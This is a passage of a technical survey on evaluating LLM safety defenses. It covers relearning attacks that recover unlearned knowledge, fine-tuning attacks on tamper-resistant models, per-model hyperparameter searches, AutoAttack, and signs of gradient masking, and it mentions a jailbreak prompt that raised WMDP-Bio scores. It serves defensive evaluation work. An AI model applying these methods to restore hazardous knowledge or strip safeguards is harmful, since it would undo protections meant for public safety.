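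When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and kept the best score from any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much as descriptions of the characters did. The runs lasted only 4 to 30 steps, at a single learning rate. The score measured how closely the answers overlapped with the original model's wording, so some of the recovery could be a return of the model's usual phrasing.

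Their own explanation is that sentence form matters more than topic. To test it, they trained a model on the TOFU collection, unlearned ten authors and tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of data. The first was other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the second was questions about different authors' full names, in the same form as the test questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, the first kind recovered nothing. The second restored the names within a few steps, even though only the first contained them.

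The researchers traced the effect to the wording of the answers. Every answer in the test began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this opening more strongly than the name that followed. Retraining on other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the name as well.

Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set before unlearning so that its questions no longer shared one form. After 50 unlearning steps, the same attack recovered nothing, but it still used the old question form. An attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could vary the attack data too.

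The evidence that form matters is weaker outside TOFU. In the Harry Potter comparison, the three kinds of text had similarity scores between 0.177 and 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1, differences too small to explain much. An evaluator should still match the attack data to the test in form as well as topic. Deeb and Roger did this by retraining and testing with the same multiple-choice format, and Łucki and colleagues did it for NPO and DPO.

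### Whether the data changes the verdict

*Erase or Hide?* scored the same unlearned models under both harmful and benign retraining. The harmful attack trained on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested the model on the rest. The benign attack trained on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Each attack had its own range of learning rates, and each score is the highest accuracy during retraining, averaged over three runs.

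These are the results for facts about celebrities, with 30% of the forget set in the harmful attack. All the models scored zero beforehand, because the researchers left out questions that an unlearned model still answered correctly:

| Method | Llama, harmful | Llama, benign | Qwen, harmful | Qwen, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 73.3% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 54.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
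| DPO | 46.7% | 15.3% | 58.8% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 18.8% | 18.6% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 75.5% | 14.3% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| KLUE | 63.0% | 28.3% | 47.9% | 22.7% |
| SSIUU | 14.3% | 13.3% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

KLUE changes only a small share of the model's neurons. SSIUU, the researchers' own method, discourages the model from developing new signals that merely suppress the forgotten answers.

On Llama, RMU was the weakest method under the attack with harmful data but the second strongest under the attack with benign data. The rankings were more similar on Qwen, where SSIUU came first and DPO and gradient ascent came last under both attacks.

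The forget set had only about 33 questions, so one question changes a score by at least three percentage points. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. None of the benign attack's scores on Llama clearly exceeds that, so they don't show that the knowledge came back. On Qwen, the benign attack clearly beat guessing only against gradient ascent.

RMU shows the same reversal more clearly on TOFU, where the score is the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduces. RMU lowered this score from 90.4% to 14.0%. Benign retraining raised it only to 20.3%, the lowest result of any method, but retraining on 30% of the forget set raised it to 91.0%, the highest. Some of that rise could come from the model learning the answers anew, because the forget set covered only two authors and the answers about each one overlap. Still, an evaluator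 who retrained only on the everyday instructions would have ranked RMU first.

Fine-tuning on harmful data isn't always the stronger attack. With only 10% of the forget set, it recovered 52.6% from the Qwen model that had unlearned by gradient ascent, while fine-tuning on everyday instructions recovered 63.6%. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) defines a relearning attack as fine-tuning on a small subset of the forget set, which excludes attacks that use harmless text. An attack of the kind it defines reversed NPO's unlearning of a set of news articles after more than 100 steps, but a defense that withstood it could still fail against fine-tuning on harmless text.

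### Attackers who already have the data

Developers can object that someone who already has the hazardous data doesn't need the model. This is a good objection when the attack data contains the answers to the test, because an attacker who trains a model on a list of facts and gets the same facts back has gained nothing.

The objection is weaker for large collections of documents, since having them is different from having a model that can answer questions about them. O'Brien and colleagues' attack, for example, used so much text that a person would need years to read it.

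The same reasoning applies to attacks that need the original model. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and RMU models, removed the directions that separated them, and raised the RMU model's score to 64.7% without training. But an attacker who had the original model could use it directly. When the researchers estimated the directions from the RMU model alone, it scored between 52.5% and 54.6%, a more realistic measure of the risk.

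The objection fails when an attacker who has only part of the data can recover the rest. In Deeb and Roger's test, the attacker already has four-fifths of the facts, so a developer could reply that the attacker gains little. But a much smaller share can be enough. In *Erase or Hide?*, training on 10% of the celebrity questions (about three) recovered 68% of the rest from the Llama model unlearned by gradient ascent. An attacker who uses general biology articles may have no hazardous data.

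Recovery can also reveal a weakness that other attackers could exploit without any fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger propose their test partly as a way to estimate the risk from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Łucki and colleagues developed such a prompt for RMU using only six WMDP questions. Adding it before each question raised the model's WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 53.9%.

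A company that fine-tunes models for customers can try to keep out hazardous data by screening their uploads. That would stop an attacker who needs the removed text, but Yoon and colleagues point out that a topic filter would miss harmless questions that share only their form with the forgotten ones.

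## Searching over settings and reporting the strongest attack

An attacker can run many attacks on the finished model and keep the best one. An evaluator therefore has to search jointly over the learning rate, number of steps, schedule and data, repeat the search for each model, and report the result that is worst for the defender.

### Why copied settings favor the defense

Evaluators sometimes tune an attack on the undefended model and then run it unchanged on the defended one. This looks fair, because both models face the same attack, but it biases the comparison. Let *r*(*M*, *s*) be the attacker's result on model *M* with settings *s*, and let *s*\* be the settings that work best on the undefended model. For the defended model *D*,

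*r*(*D*, *s*\*) ≤ the highest *r*(*D*, *s*) over all settings *s*

If an evaluator tunes an attack on the undefended model and reuses the settings on the defended one, the defended model may face a much weaker attack than it could. Suppose that a low learning rate recovers 70% of some knowledge from the undefended model and 30% from the defended one, while a high rate recovers 65% and 62%. An evaluator who uses the low rate on both models will conclude that the defense reduces recovery by 40 percentage points. Tuning the attack on each model separately shows a reduction of only 8 points. Reusing the settings can only overstate the defense's effect, because the undefended model already faces its strongest attack.

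In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured how much weaker attacks on image classifiers become when the same settings are used against every model. They attacked six models, five of them defended, and tried up to 96 settings per attack. One of the attacks, Carlini–Wagner, looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier err. Using one setting for every model weakened it by 16%, beyond the loss from trying fewer settings and repeats. A setting ten times too high or too low weakened it by almost 50%. Brendel and colleagues were promoting their own attack, which was not weakened by sharing a setting, but they had tuned its rivals extensively.

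With images, the attacker can also use different settings for different inputs. If one setting breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70, robust accuracy is 60% under either setting alone and 30% when the attacker uses both. A fine-tuning run produces a whole model, so evaluators usually report the best single run. However, an attacker could keep several models and put each question to all of them.

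### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that evaluators would no longer have to tune the step size by hand. It works as follows:

1. The first step has size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. Each later move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.
2. The program reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
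3. At a checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged last time and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since.
4. After halving the step size, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

At the first checkpoint, for example, the program halves the step size if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects an attack that repeats a cycle without making progress. If the loss repeatedly rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 and then drops back to 1, three quarters of the steps raise it, but it never exceeds 4.

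The attack takes large steps at first to explore the region, then smaller steps to refine the best image it has found. The checkpoints are fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run also explores for longer.

Croce and Hein fixed every numerical setting in Auto-PGD except the number of steps, which the evaluator chooses. Unlike the step size, the number of steps has no best value, because it reflects how much computation the evaluator has available. It also matters more in Auto-PGD than in ordinary PGD, where the loss usually levels off after a few steps and a longer run may add little. On four models, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum did at any of seven fixed step sizes.

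An automatic choice isn't always the best, however. Auto-PGD with the usual loss beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. Most of the other 11 had defenses that made the gradient unreliable, and a fixed step size of 2ε worked best on those.

### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

A well-chosen step size doesn't help if the gradient of the loss is zero. The gradient of the usual loss, −ln *p*, shrinks toward zero as *p*, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1. A defender can cause this by multiplying every logit by a large constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions. With three classes and logits of 10, 8 and 5, *p* is about 88%. Multiplying the logits by 100 brings *p* so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero.

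Croce and Hein therefore wrote a second version of Auto-PGD with a different loss:

−(*z*ᶜ − *z*ʷ) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃)

Here *z*ᶜ is the logit of the correct class, *z*ʷ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and *z*₁ and *z*₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. In the example, this loss is −2/5 both before and after the multiplication.

AutoAttack runs versions of both attacks along with two older ones, and it counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. The last column of this table gives the largest gap, on any of 49 models, between an attack's result and that of the best attack on the same model:

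| Attack | How it searches | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | Raises the loss on the correct class | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | Aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores | 70 points |

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model, but all three never failed on the same model. The attacks also succeed on different images. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the individual attacks, in the order of the table, and 18.5% under the combination. The model's developers had reported 52.4%.

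Croce and Hein used the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but one of the 49 models without random components scored lower than their developers had reported, 13 by more than ten percentage points and eight by more than 30. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had run PGD with 180 restarts. In nine tests of defenses that add randomness to the classifier, all the scores were lower than reported, seven by more than ten points.

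These drops don't measure the effect of tuning alone, since AutoAttack also added new losses and new kinds of attack. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set. Models with ordinary adversarial training mostly had small drops, and the best-known one fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense. Because AutoAttack's settings are public and fixed, a developer can end up with a defense that resists its four attacks but fails against one designed specifically for that defense.

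### A search for every model and attack

Fine-tuning attacks have more settings to search than attacks on images. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues ran a separate search for almost every pairing of 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacks were:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful answers
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text from books
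- full fine-tuning on harmful answers in French
- three attacks that add set phrases to the harmful examples
- the embedding attack that Schwinn and Geisler had used against circuit breakers

Each search had 40 trials. A program called Optuna used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. It varied the learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-3, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. The batch size, the optimizer and the 1,350 training examples stayed the same. Even without the learning rate, the LoRA attacks had 144 possible combinations of settings, so 40 trials could test only a fraction of them.

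The researchers scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automated grader that rates answers from 0 to 1. They discarded every trial in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by more than 10% of its original value, so a model that started at 45% had to stay at or above 40.5%. They then reported the most harmful of the remaining trials.

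Optuna optimized only for harmfulness, and the researchers applied the limit afterward. Some of the 40 trials may therefore have tested settings that ruin the model, and a search that also accounted for capability might have found stronger attacks within the limit.

Every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and the model defended with CRL, which is based on contrastive learning, reached 0.87. TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18%. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

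One of the attacks with added phrases was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models. An evaluator who used only that attack would have missed the strongest attack on the other seven.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models themselves. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to 7–9%, but average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

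The attacks were tuned while these defenses used default settings, which a developer could object to. When the researchers also tuned Booster and a version of TAR, the defenses improved mainly against the weakened attack, which had at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning lowered Booster's score against that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack.

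The researchers did not search over settings for the embedding attack because each run used seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack. The embedding attack looked fairly weak on the larger models, but the comparison is unfair because they had tuned all the other attacks.

### A ranking that depends on the configuration

Attack settings can also decide which of two defenses looks better. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared circuit breakers with RepBend, a related defense that also pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original values. They ran embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B with 41 harmful requests and six configurations. The table gives the number of requests for which StrongREJECT's grader scored the answer above 0.5:

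| Configuration | RepBend | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (2%) | 5 (12%) |
| 2 | 4 (10%) | 5 (12%) |
| 3 | 8 (20%) | 1 (2%) |
| 4 | 5 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| 5 | 2 (5%) | 5 (12%) |
| 6 | 1 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
| Most harmful answer to each request | 16 (39%) | 12 (29%) |

RepBend looks more robust than circuit breakers under three configurations and less robust under the other three. It looks eight times as vulnerable under the third configuration but only a fifth as vulnerable under the first, so an evaluator who used just one of these could have ranked the defenses either way. With so few requests, a gap of five to one could easily be luck. The configurations also differed in learning rate, starting text and stopping rule at the same time, so the results don't show which of these reversed the ranking.

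The last row comes closest to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can try all six configurations on each request. Both figures in that row are about double those for the best single configuration.

Even this result depends on the grader. The grader from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, put RepBend at 73% and circuit breakers at 90%, the opposite order. Simko and colleagues found that this grader often counts an answer as harmful because of its opening words, even when the rest is nonsense.

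The researchers were proposing a rival defense, CRL, so they had a reason to show that existing defenses were unreliable, but no obvious stake in which of those two did better. The strongest version of CRL failed on only two of the 41 requests. In *TamperBench*, CRL barely reduced worst-case harmfulness after tampering, but its developers had designed it to resist malicious prompts and embeddings, not fine-tuning.

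### The expected best of *k* trials

The strongest attack in a search depends on how many trials the evaluator ran. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report this without running any more experiments. Suppose that an evaluator has run *N* trials with randomly drawn settings and sorted the results from lowest to highest, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. The estimated best result from *k* trials is the sum, over all *N* results, of

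*v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*N*)ᵏ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ᵏ]

A result picked at random is at most *v*ᵢ with probability *i*/*N*, so all *k* picks are at most *v*ᵢ with probability (*i*/*N*)ᵏ. The probability that the best pick is exactly *v*ᵢ is (*i*/*N*)ᵏ minus the probability that all *k* picks are at most the next lower result.

In an invented example, an evaluator attacks two unlearned models with five random settings each. Afterward, Model A scores 26%, 27%, 28%, 35% and 60% on WMDP-Bio, and Model B scores 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%.

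| Trials (*k*) | A, Dodge's formula | B, Dodge's formula | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 40.8% | 42.8% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 45.6% | 41.2% | 49.3% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 42.0% |

Model A holds up better on average against an attacker who runs only one trial, but model B holds up better on average against an attacker who runs two or more. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between two text classifiers. The simpler classifier did better with fewer than ten trials, and the more complex one did better with more.

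The corrected columns use a formula from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which proved that the original estimate is too low on average. The original formula allows the same result to be picked more than once, so five picks from five results miss the best one 33% of the time. The corrected formula averages the best result over every possible set of *k* different trials. For model A with *k* = 2, there are ten pairs. The best result is 27% in one pair, 28% in two, 35% in three and 60% in four, which gives an average of 42.8%. In an attack evaluation, an estimate that is too low makes the defense look better than it is.

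Model A's corrected curve is still rising steeply at five trials, which suggests the search was too short, but neither formula can predict what a sixth trial would find. Both formulas also apply only if the evaluator drew the settings independently at random. They therefore don't apply to the trials in *TamperBench*, where each choice depended on earlier results, or to the six configurations that Simko and colleagues chose by hand.

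### How a search range can mislead

The evaluator also has to choose the range of settings to search, and a different range can lead to the opposite conclusion. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with optimizers for training an image classifier in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They repeated an earlier comparison that tuned only the learning rate, and ordinary gradient descent beat Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. When they also tuned a small constant in the denominator of Adam's update, which the earlier researchers had left at its default, all the optimizers performed about equally well.

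Both comparisons used a systematic search and reported the best result for each optimizer. Statistical tests would not have revealed the problem, because they measure variation between runs within a search range, not the effect of choosing that range.

Cooper and colleagues suggest imagining a demon that can run any search within a time limit and show only the results it chooses. A conclusion is reliable only if the demon couldn't have led the reader to the opposite one. They also developed a version of random search that provably avoids contradictory conclusions within a fixed time limit, though its conclusions can still be false.

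Their work is about training methods, but the argument also applies to attacks. When an evaluator tests a single defense, a poor range of settings can only make the defense look stronger, because adding settings to a search never lowers its best result. When the evaluator compares two defenses, the range can favor either one. A developer comparing a new defense with older ones could choose a range in which the new one happens to do well, without intending to mislead anyone.

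Readers often can't check how widely a paper searched over settings. In a sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 8% reported the limits of the search.

### Choosing the best run on separate data

Luck raises the highest score more when there are more runs or the test is shorter. The effect is small for five runs on WMDP-Bio. But suppose that 40 fine-tuned models each answer 30% of all possible harmful requests, and an evaluator tests them on 100 requests. Each score will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points due to luck. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 40 scores will be about 40% on average, even though every model's true rate is 30%. With 1,000 requests, it will be about 33%.

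The standard remedy in machine learning is to use one set of data for selection and another for reporting. An evaluator can split the harmful requests into two groups, pick the run that succeeds most often on the first, and report its score on the second. The same kind of split would remove the advantage that Deeb and Roger's attack gained when they chose its best run by its performance on the held-out answers.

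Hossain and colleagues chose runs by their StrongREJECT scores and reported those same scores, which may be inflated by luck. Luck can't explain scores above 0.8, but it could matter for a difference as small as the one between 0.87 and 0.88. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers don't have this problem, because the attacker can check every altered image directly.

### The cost of a search

*TamperBench* used 40 trials for each combination of 21 models and eight attacks, a total of 6,720 fine-tuning runs. Searching this way is impractical for larger attacks. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so 40 trials would take about 28 days on the same processors.

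Expanding some parts of a search strengthens the attack more than expanding others. In separate searches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues found that adding two optimizers didn't produce a stronger attack, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Brendel and colleagues' attack on images lost only about 4% of its performance when they used one setting instead of eight, but between 15% and 19% when they also cut the repeats from five to one.

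Random search usually makes better use of a limited number of trials than grid search. A grid of five learning rates and five batch sizes takes 25 trials but tests only five learning rates, while 25 random trials test 25 different ones. This finer coverage is useful when the learning rate matters far more than the batch size.

Another way to save computation is to run short trials and extend only the promising ones. This is risky when a defense works by delaying the attack, because even settings that would eventually succeed may look like failures in a short trial.

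## Telling a robust model from an attack that failed

When a search over attack settings finds no successful attack, the defense may have worked, or every run may have failed for some other reason. The final scores look the same either way, but a few extra runs and measurements help an evaluator tell which happened.

### Attacking a reference model

The simplest check is to run the same attack on a model it should break. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defense works.

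For safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, the obvious reference is the undefended version of the same model, which Zloczower and colleagues attacked alongside each group of six defended models. Unlearning is harder to check because an undefended model still has the knowledge, so the attack has nothing to recover. The evaluator instead needs a model whose hidden knowledge is known to be recoverable. A model that never learned the material can be used to measure new learning during the attack, since it has no hidden knowledge to recover.

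*Distance Is Not Enough* compared several unlearned models with one that had never seen the forgotten material. The researchers used a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which had to forget a tenth of the TOFU questions about invented authors. They tested RMU, NPO and their own method, FRP, which sets selected weights to zero. They measured recovery by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. For example, a model that needs 90% of the answer scores 0.1.

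In these results, each attack made one pass through the whole collection, including the forgotten questions. The number in brackets is the model's general ability on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Never taught | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 (0.593) | 0.035 (0.581) | 0.085 (0.568) | 0.062 (0.405) |
| AdamW, rate 1e-5 | 0.068 (0.588) | 0.461 (0.587) | 0.137 (0.576) | 0.120 (0.484) |
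| AdamW, rate 1e-4 | 0.109 (0.446) | 0.134 (0.445) | 0.134 (0.442) | 0.129 (0.337) |
| SGD, rate 1e-4 | 0.059 (0.592) | 0.035 (0.581) | 0.091 (0.571) | 0.064 (0.416) |
| SGD with momentum, rate 1e-4 | 0.060 (0.592) | 0.035 (0.574) | 0.096 (0.571) | 0.076 (0.439) |
| Adafactor, rate 1e-4 | 0.083 (0.297) | 0.088 (0.274) | 0.086 (0.280) | 0.079 (0.108) |
| Adagrad, rate 1e-4 | 0.083 (0.583) | 0.597 (0.590) | 0.208 (0.586) | 0.137 (0.489) |

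SGD, or plain gradient descent, recovered almost nothing from any model. An evaluator who used it only on FRP would have seen the score move from 0.062 to 0.064 and might have reported excellent robustness. The RMU results show that SGD was a weak attack, since it left that model at 0.035 while Adagrad raised it to 0.597.

SGD with momentum did little better, and Adafactor badly damaged every model. The paper therefore concludes that three of the five optimizer settings were not attacks. It counts a setting only if it raises at least one model's score by 0.10 or more. AdamW at a learning rate of 1e-4 also narrowly fails this test, since it raised RMU's score by 0.099. At that rate the three unlearning methods look almost equally robust, whereas at 1e-5 RMU's score is nearly four times as high as FRP's.

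These results don't show that SGD is useless to an attacker. All five optimizers ran at the same learning rate, which was too high for AdamW and probably far too low for SGD, whose steps shrink with the gradient. The paper also concludes that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate, but showing this would require searching over learning rates for each optimizer.

An evaluator can also discard a good attack because the reference model is unsuitable. In these experiments, one pass through only the forgotten questions left RMU at 0.038, but the same recipe raised a different RMU model from 0.056 to 0.420 in the paper's main experiments. The attack would seem worthless if tested only on the first model, so it is safer to use more than one reference.

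The model that had never been trained on the forgotten questions shows how much new knowledge the attack added. After one pass with AdamW at 1e-5, its score had risen by only 0.008, so nearly all of RMU's gain was recovered knowledge. After ten passes, RMU reached 0.999 and FRP reached 0.752, but the model without prior training on the questions had also reached 0.365, so a substantial part of the increase could have been new learning.

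A model can also seem to resist relearning because it never forgot anything. As a control, the researchers added random noise to the weights of a larger model, which lowered its score on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP from 58.3% to 56.2%. An attack that fine-tuned the model on harmless data then lowered the score to 53.5%. FRP lowered the score to 42.9%, and the same attack then brought it to 41.7%. The noise had removed almost no knowledge that an attack could restore, yet it looks slightly more robust than FRP when judged only by the change in score during the attack.

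Success on a reference model is only a minimum requirement for an attack. For example, Rosati and colleagues' relearning attack at a learning rate of 1e-6 raised an undefended model's WMDP-Bio score above 60% but made almost no progress against TAR.

### Measuring general ability during the attack

A broken model is of little use to an attacker, so an evaluator has to measure the model's general ability throughout the attack and decide how much of it can be lost before the attack no longer counts as a success. Where the evaluator sets this limit can change whether they conclude that the model is robust.

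Hossain and colleagues counted only attacked models that lost at most 10% of their MMLU-Pro accuracy. When they raised this limit to 20% without changing the attacks, the highest harmfulness scores rose, with especially large jumps for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

The 10% limit is also small relative to the test's sampling error. With 560 questions, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, and the limit is only 4.5 points below the starting score. Using the same questions before and after the attack cancels some of this error, but chance could still decide a close case. The choice of test matters too. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, each of four other tests, covering instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. In the remaining cases, a rejected model had kept most of another ability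 that an attacker might want.

The starting point for measuring the loss is another choice. In Zloczower and colleagues' attack on Zephyr with CTRAP, general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, while the undefended Zephyr started at 0.664. Three reasonable ways of measuring the loss give different answers:

| Measure of general ability | Loss | Within a 10% limit? | Within a 20% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
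| Compared with the defended model before the attack | 13% | No | Yes |
| The same comparison, after subtracting 0.25 for guessing | 23% | No | No |
| Compared with the undefended model before the attack | 25% | No | No |

These verdicts apply only to the last checkpoint, and an earlier one might have been less damaged. If evaluators publish harmfulness and ability at every checkpoint, readers can apply their own limit on damage.

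A limit on performance loss relative to the defended model can be too generous when the defense has already seriously damaged the model. For example, TAR cut one model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18%. Under a 10% limit, accuracy could fall further to about 16% and the model's abilities would still count as largely preserved. An attacker would more likely compare the attacked model with other models available for download.

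Damage from a defense can also look like robustness. In the main experiment of *Distance Is Not Enough*, the attack recovered the least knowledge from FRP, raising its score by 0.059 compared with 0.644 for RMU, roughly an elevenfold difference. But FRP's general ability was already much lower than RMU's. When the researchers varied the strength of each method and compared models of similar ability, the attack recovered only two to three times as much from RMU as from FRP, so the main experiment had greatly exaggerated FRP's advantage.

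### Defenses that make the model collapse

Self-destructing defenses are designed to make a model lose its general abilities when an attacker trains it to be harmful. *SDD* (2025) trains a model to respond to harmful requests with fluent, high-quality answers that are unrelated to the request. An attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers must make those high-quality answers less likely, and *SDD* argues that this damages the model's responses in general. *CTRAP* (2025) tries to set up the model so that harmful training pushes it toward repeating the word "error".

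SEAM, the defense in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), uses gradients instead. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*ₒ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. One small step of harmful training at learning rate η changes the ordinary loss by approximately

−η(*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ)

SEAM trains the model so that these gradients point in opposing directions. Their product is then negative, so the ordinary loss rises as the harmful loss falls.

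For such defenses, a collapse during the attack may be the intended result, but a badly tuned attack can also cause one. Two controls help identify the cause:

| Undefended model, harmful data | Defended model, harmful data | Defended model, harmless data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses | Collapses | Either result | The attack settings are too aggressive |
| Learns | Collapses | Collapses | The defense interferes with all training |
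| Learns | Collapses | Learns | The defense makes harmful training destructive under these settings |

Even the last result covers only attacks that train solely on harmful examples, as Zloczower and colleagues' attack did. Attackers who want a useful model have reason to include ordinary text too. Suppose the gradients of the loss on harmful examples and the loss on ordinary text have equal lengths, and the cosine between them is *c*. A small gradient step on the sum of the two losses then lowers each one by 1 + *c* times as much as a step on that loss alone. Both losses still fall at half the normal rate when *c* is −0.5, and they stop falling only when the gradients are exactly opposed and *c* is −1. To stop such an attack, the defense would therefore have to keep the gradients almost exactly opposed throughout, and an evaluation that uses only harmful data can't establish that it does.

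### Signs of masked gradients

A defense can also stop an attack by gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless but leaves the underlying weakness in place. For example, if a classifier rounded its scores to many decimal places before choosing a label, its decisions would hardly change, but the gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations without a usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks that stayed within the original threat models defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

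The researchers listed five signs that an attack on images may be failing for this reason. Most of them suggest a similar check for fine-tuning:

| Sign in attacks on images | Why it is suspicious | Closest check for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | The longer attack should do at least as well, so it has probably become stuck | Compare early checkpoints with later ones |
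| An attack without access to the weights beats one with access | Having more information should never hurt the attacker | Compare full fine-tuning with more restricted attacks |
| An attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails | The attacker could replace the image entirely | Train on the test answers and see whether the model can memorize them |
| Random changes find errors that a gradient attack misses | The gradient should find them more efficiently | Compare runs with different seeds |
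| A larger limit does not increase success | Every smaller change is still allowed | Add steps and data, and see whether recovery increases |

Comparing weaker attackers with stronger ones is a good way to tell whether a language model is robust or the attack was badly configured. Full fine-tuning can reach any weights that LoRA can, so it should be at least as effective an attack. When LoRA broke TAR, a safeguard against fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning with the same settings failed, the second attack was probably badly configured. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that such safeguards can also fail against attacks that involve no training.

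The memorization check is useful when an attack appears to stall. If a model can't learn even a short list of answers after repeated training on it, the training isn't working. Learning the list doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge, because the training may have taught it the answers.

Early checkpoints are weaker evidence in fine-tuning than in attacks on images, because longer training can overfit or damage a model even if it has no masked gradients. Random search is even less useful there, since a language model has billions of weights and changing them at random will rarely produce a useful attack. But large differences between seeds, such as those in the attacks on TAR, are a similar warning that an attack succeeds only when it happens to follow a good optimization path.

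Tramèr and colleagues describe a clear case of masking. A defense called *k*-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest signals in each layer of an image classifier and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals survive, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient is informative only very close to the image. The defense's developers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each image, and their attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%, so adding the defense had made adversarial training less effective.

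Against another defense, the researchers tried a few thousand random changes to each image, which reduced a digit classifier's accuracy below 50%. They then found that the classifier's own randomness made it misclassify even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submitted the same unaltered image 100 times would have a 99.4% chance of at least one error.

The absence of these signs does not prove robustness, because Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case of masking. The list still has some value, because the best-known form of adversarial training passed all five checks and kept an accuracy of 47% in their tests.

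### What a full sweep can miss

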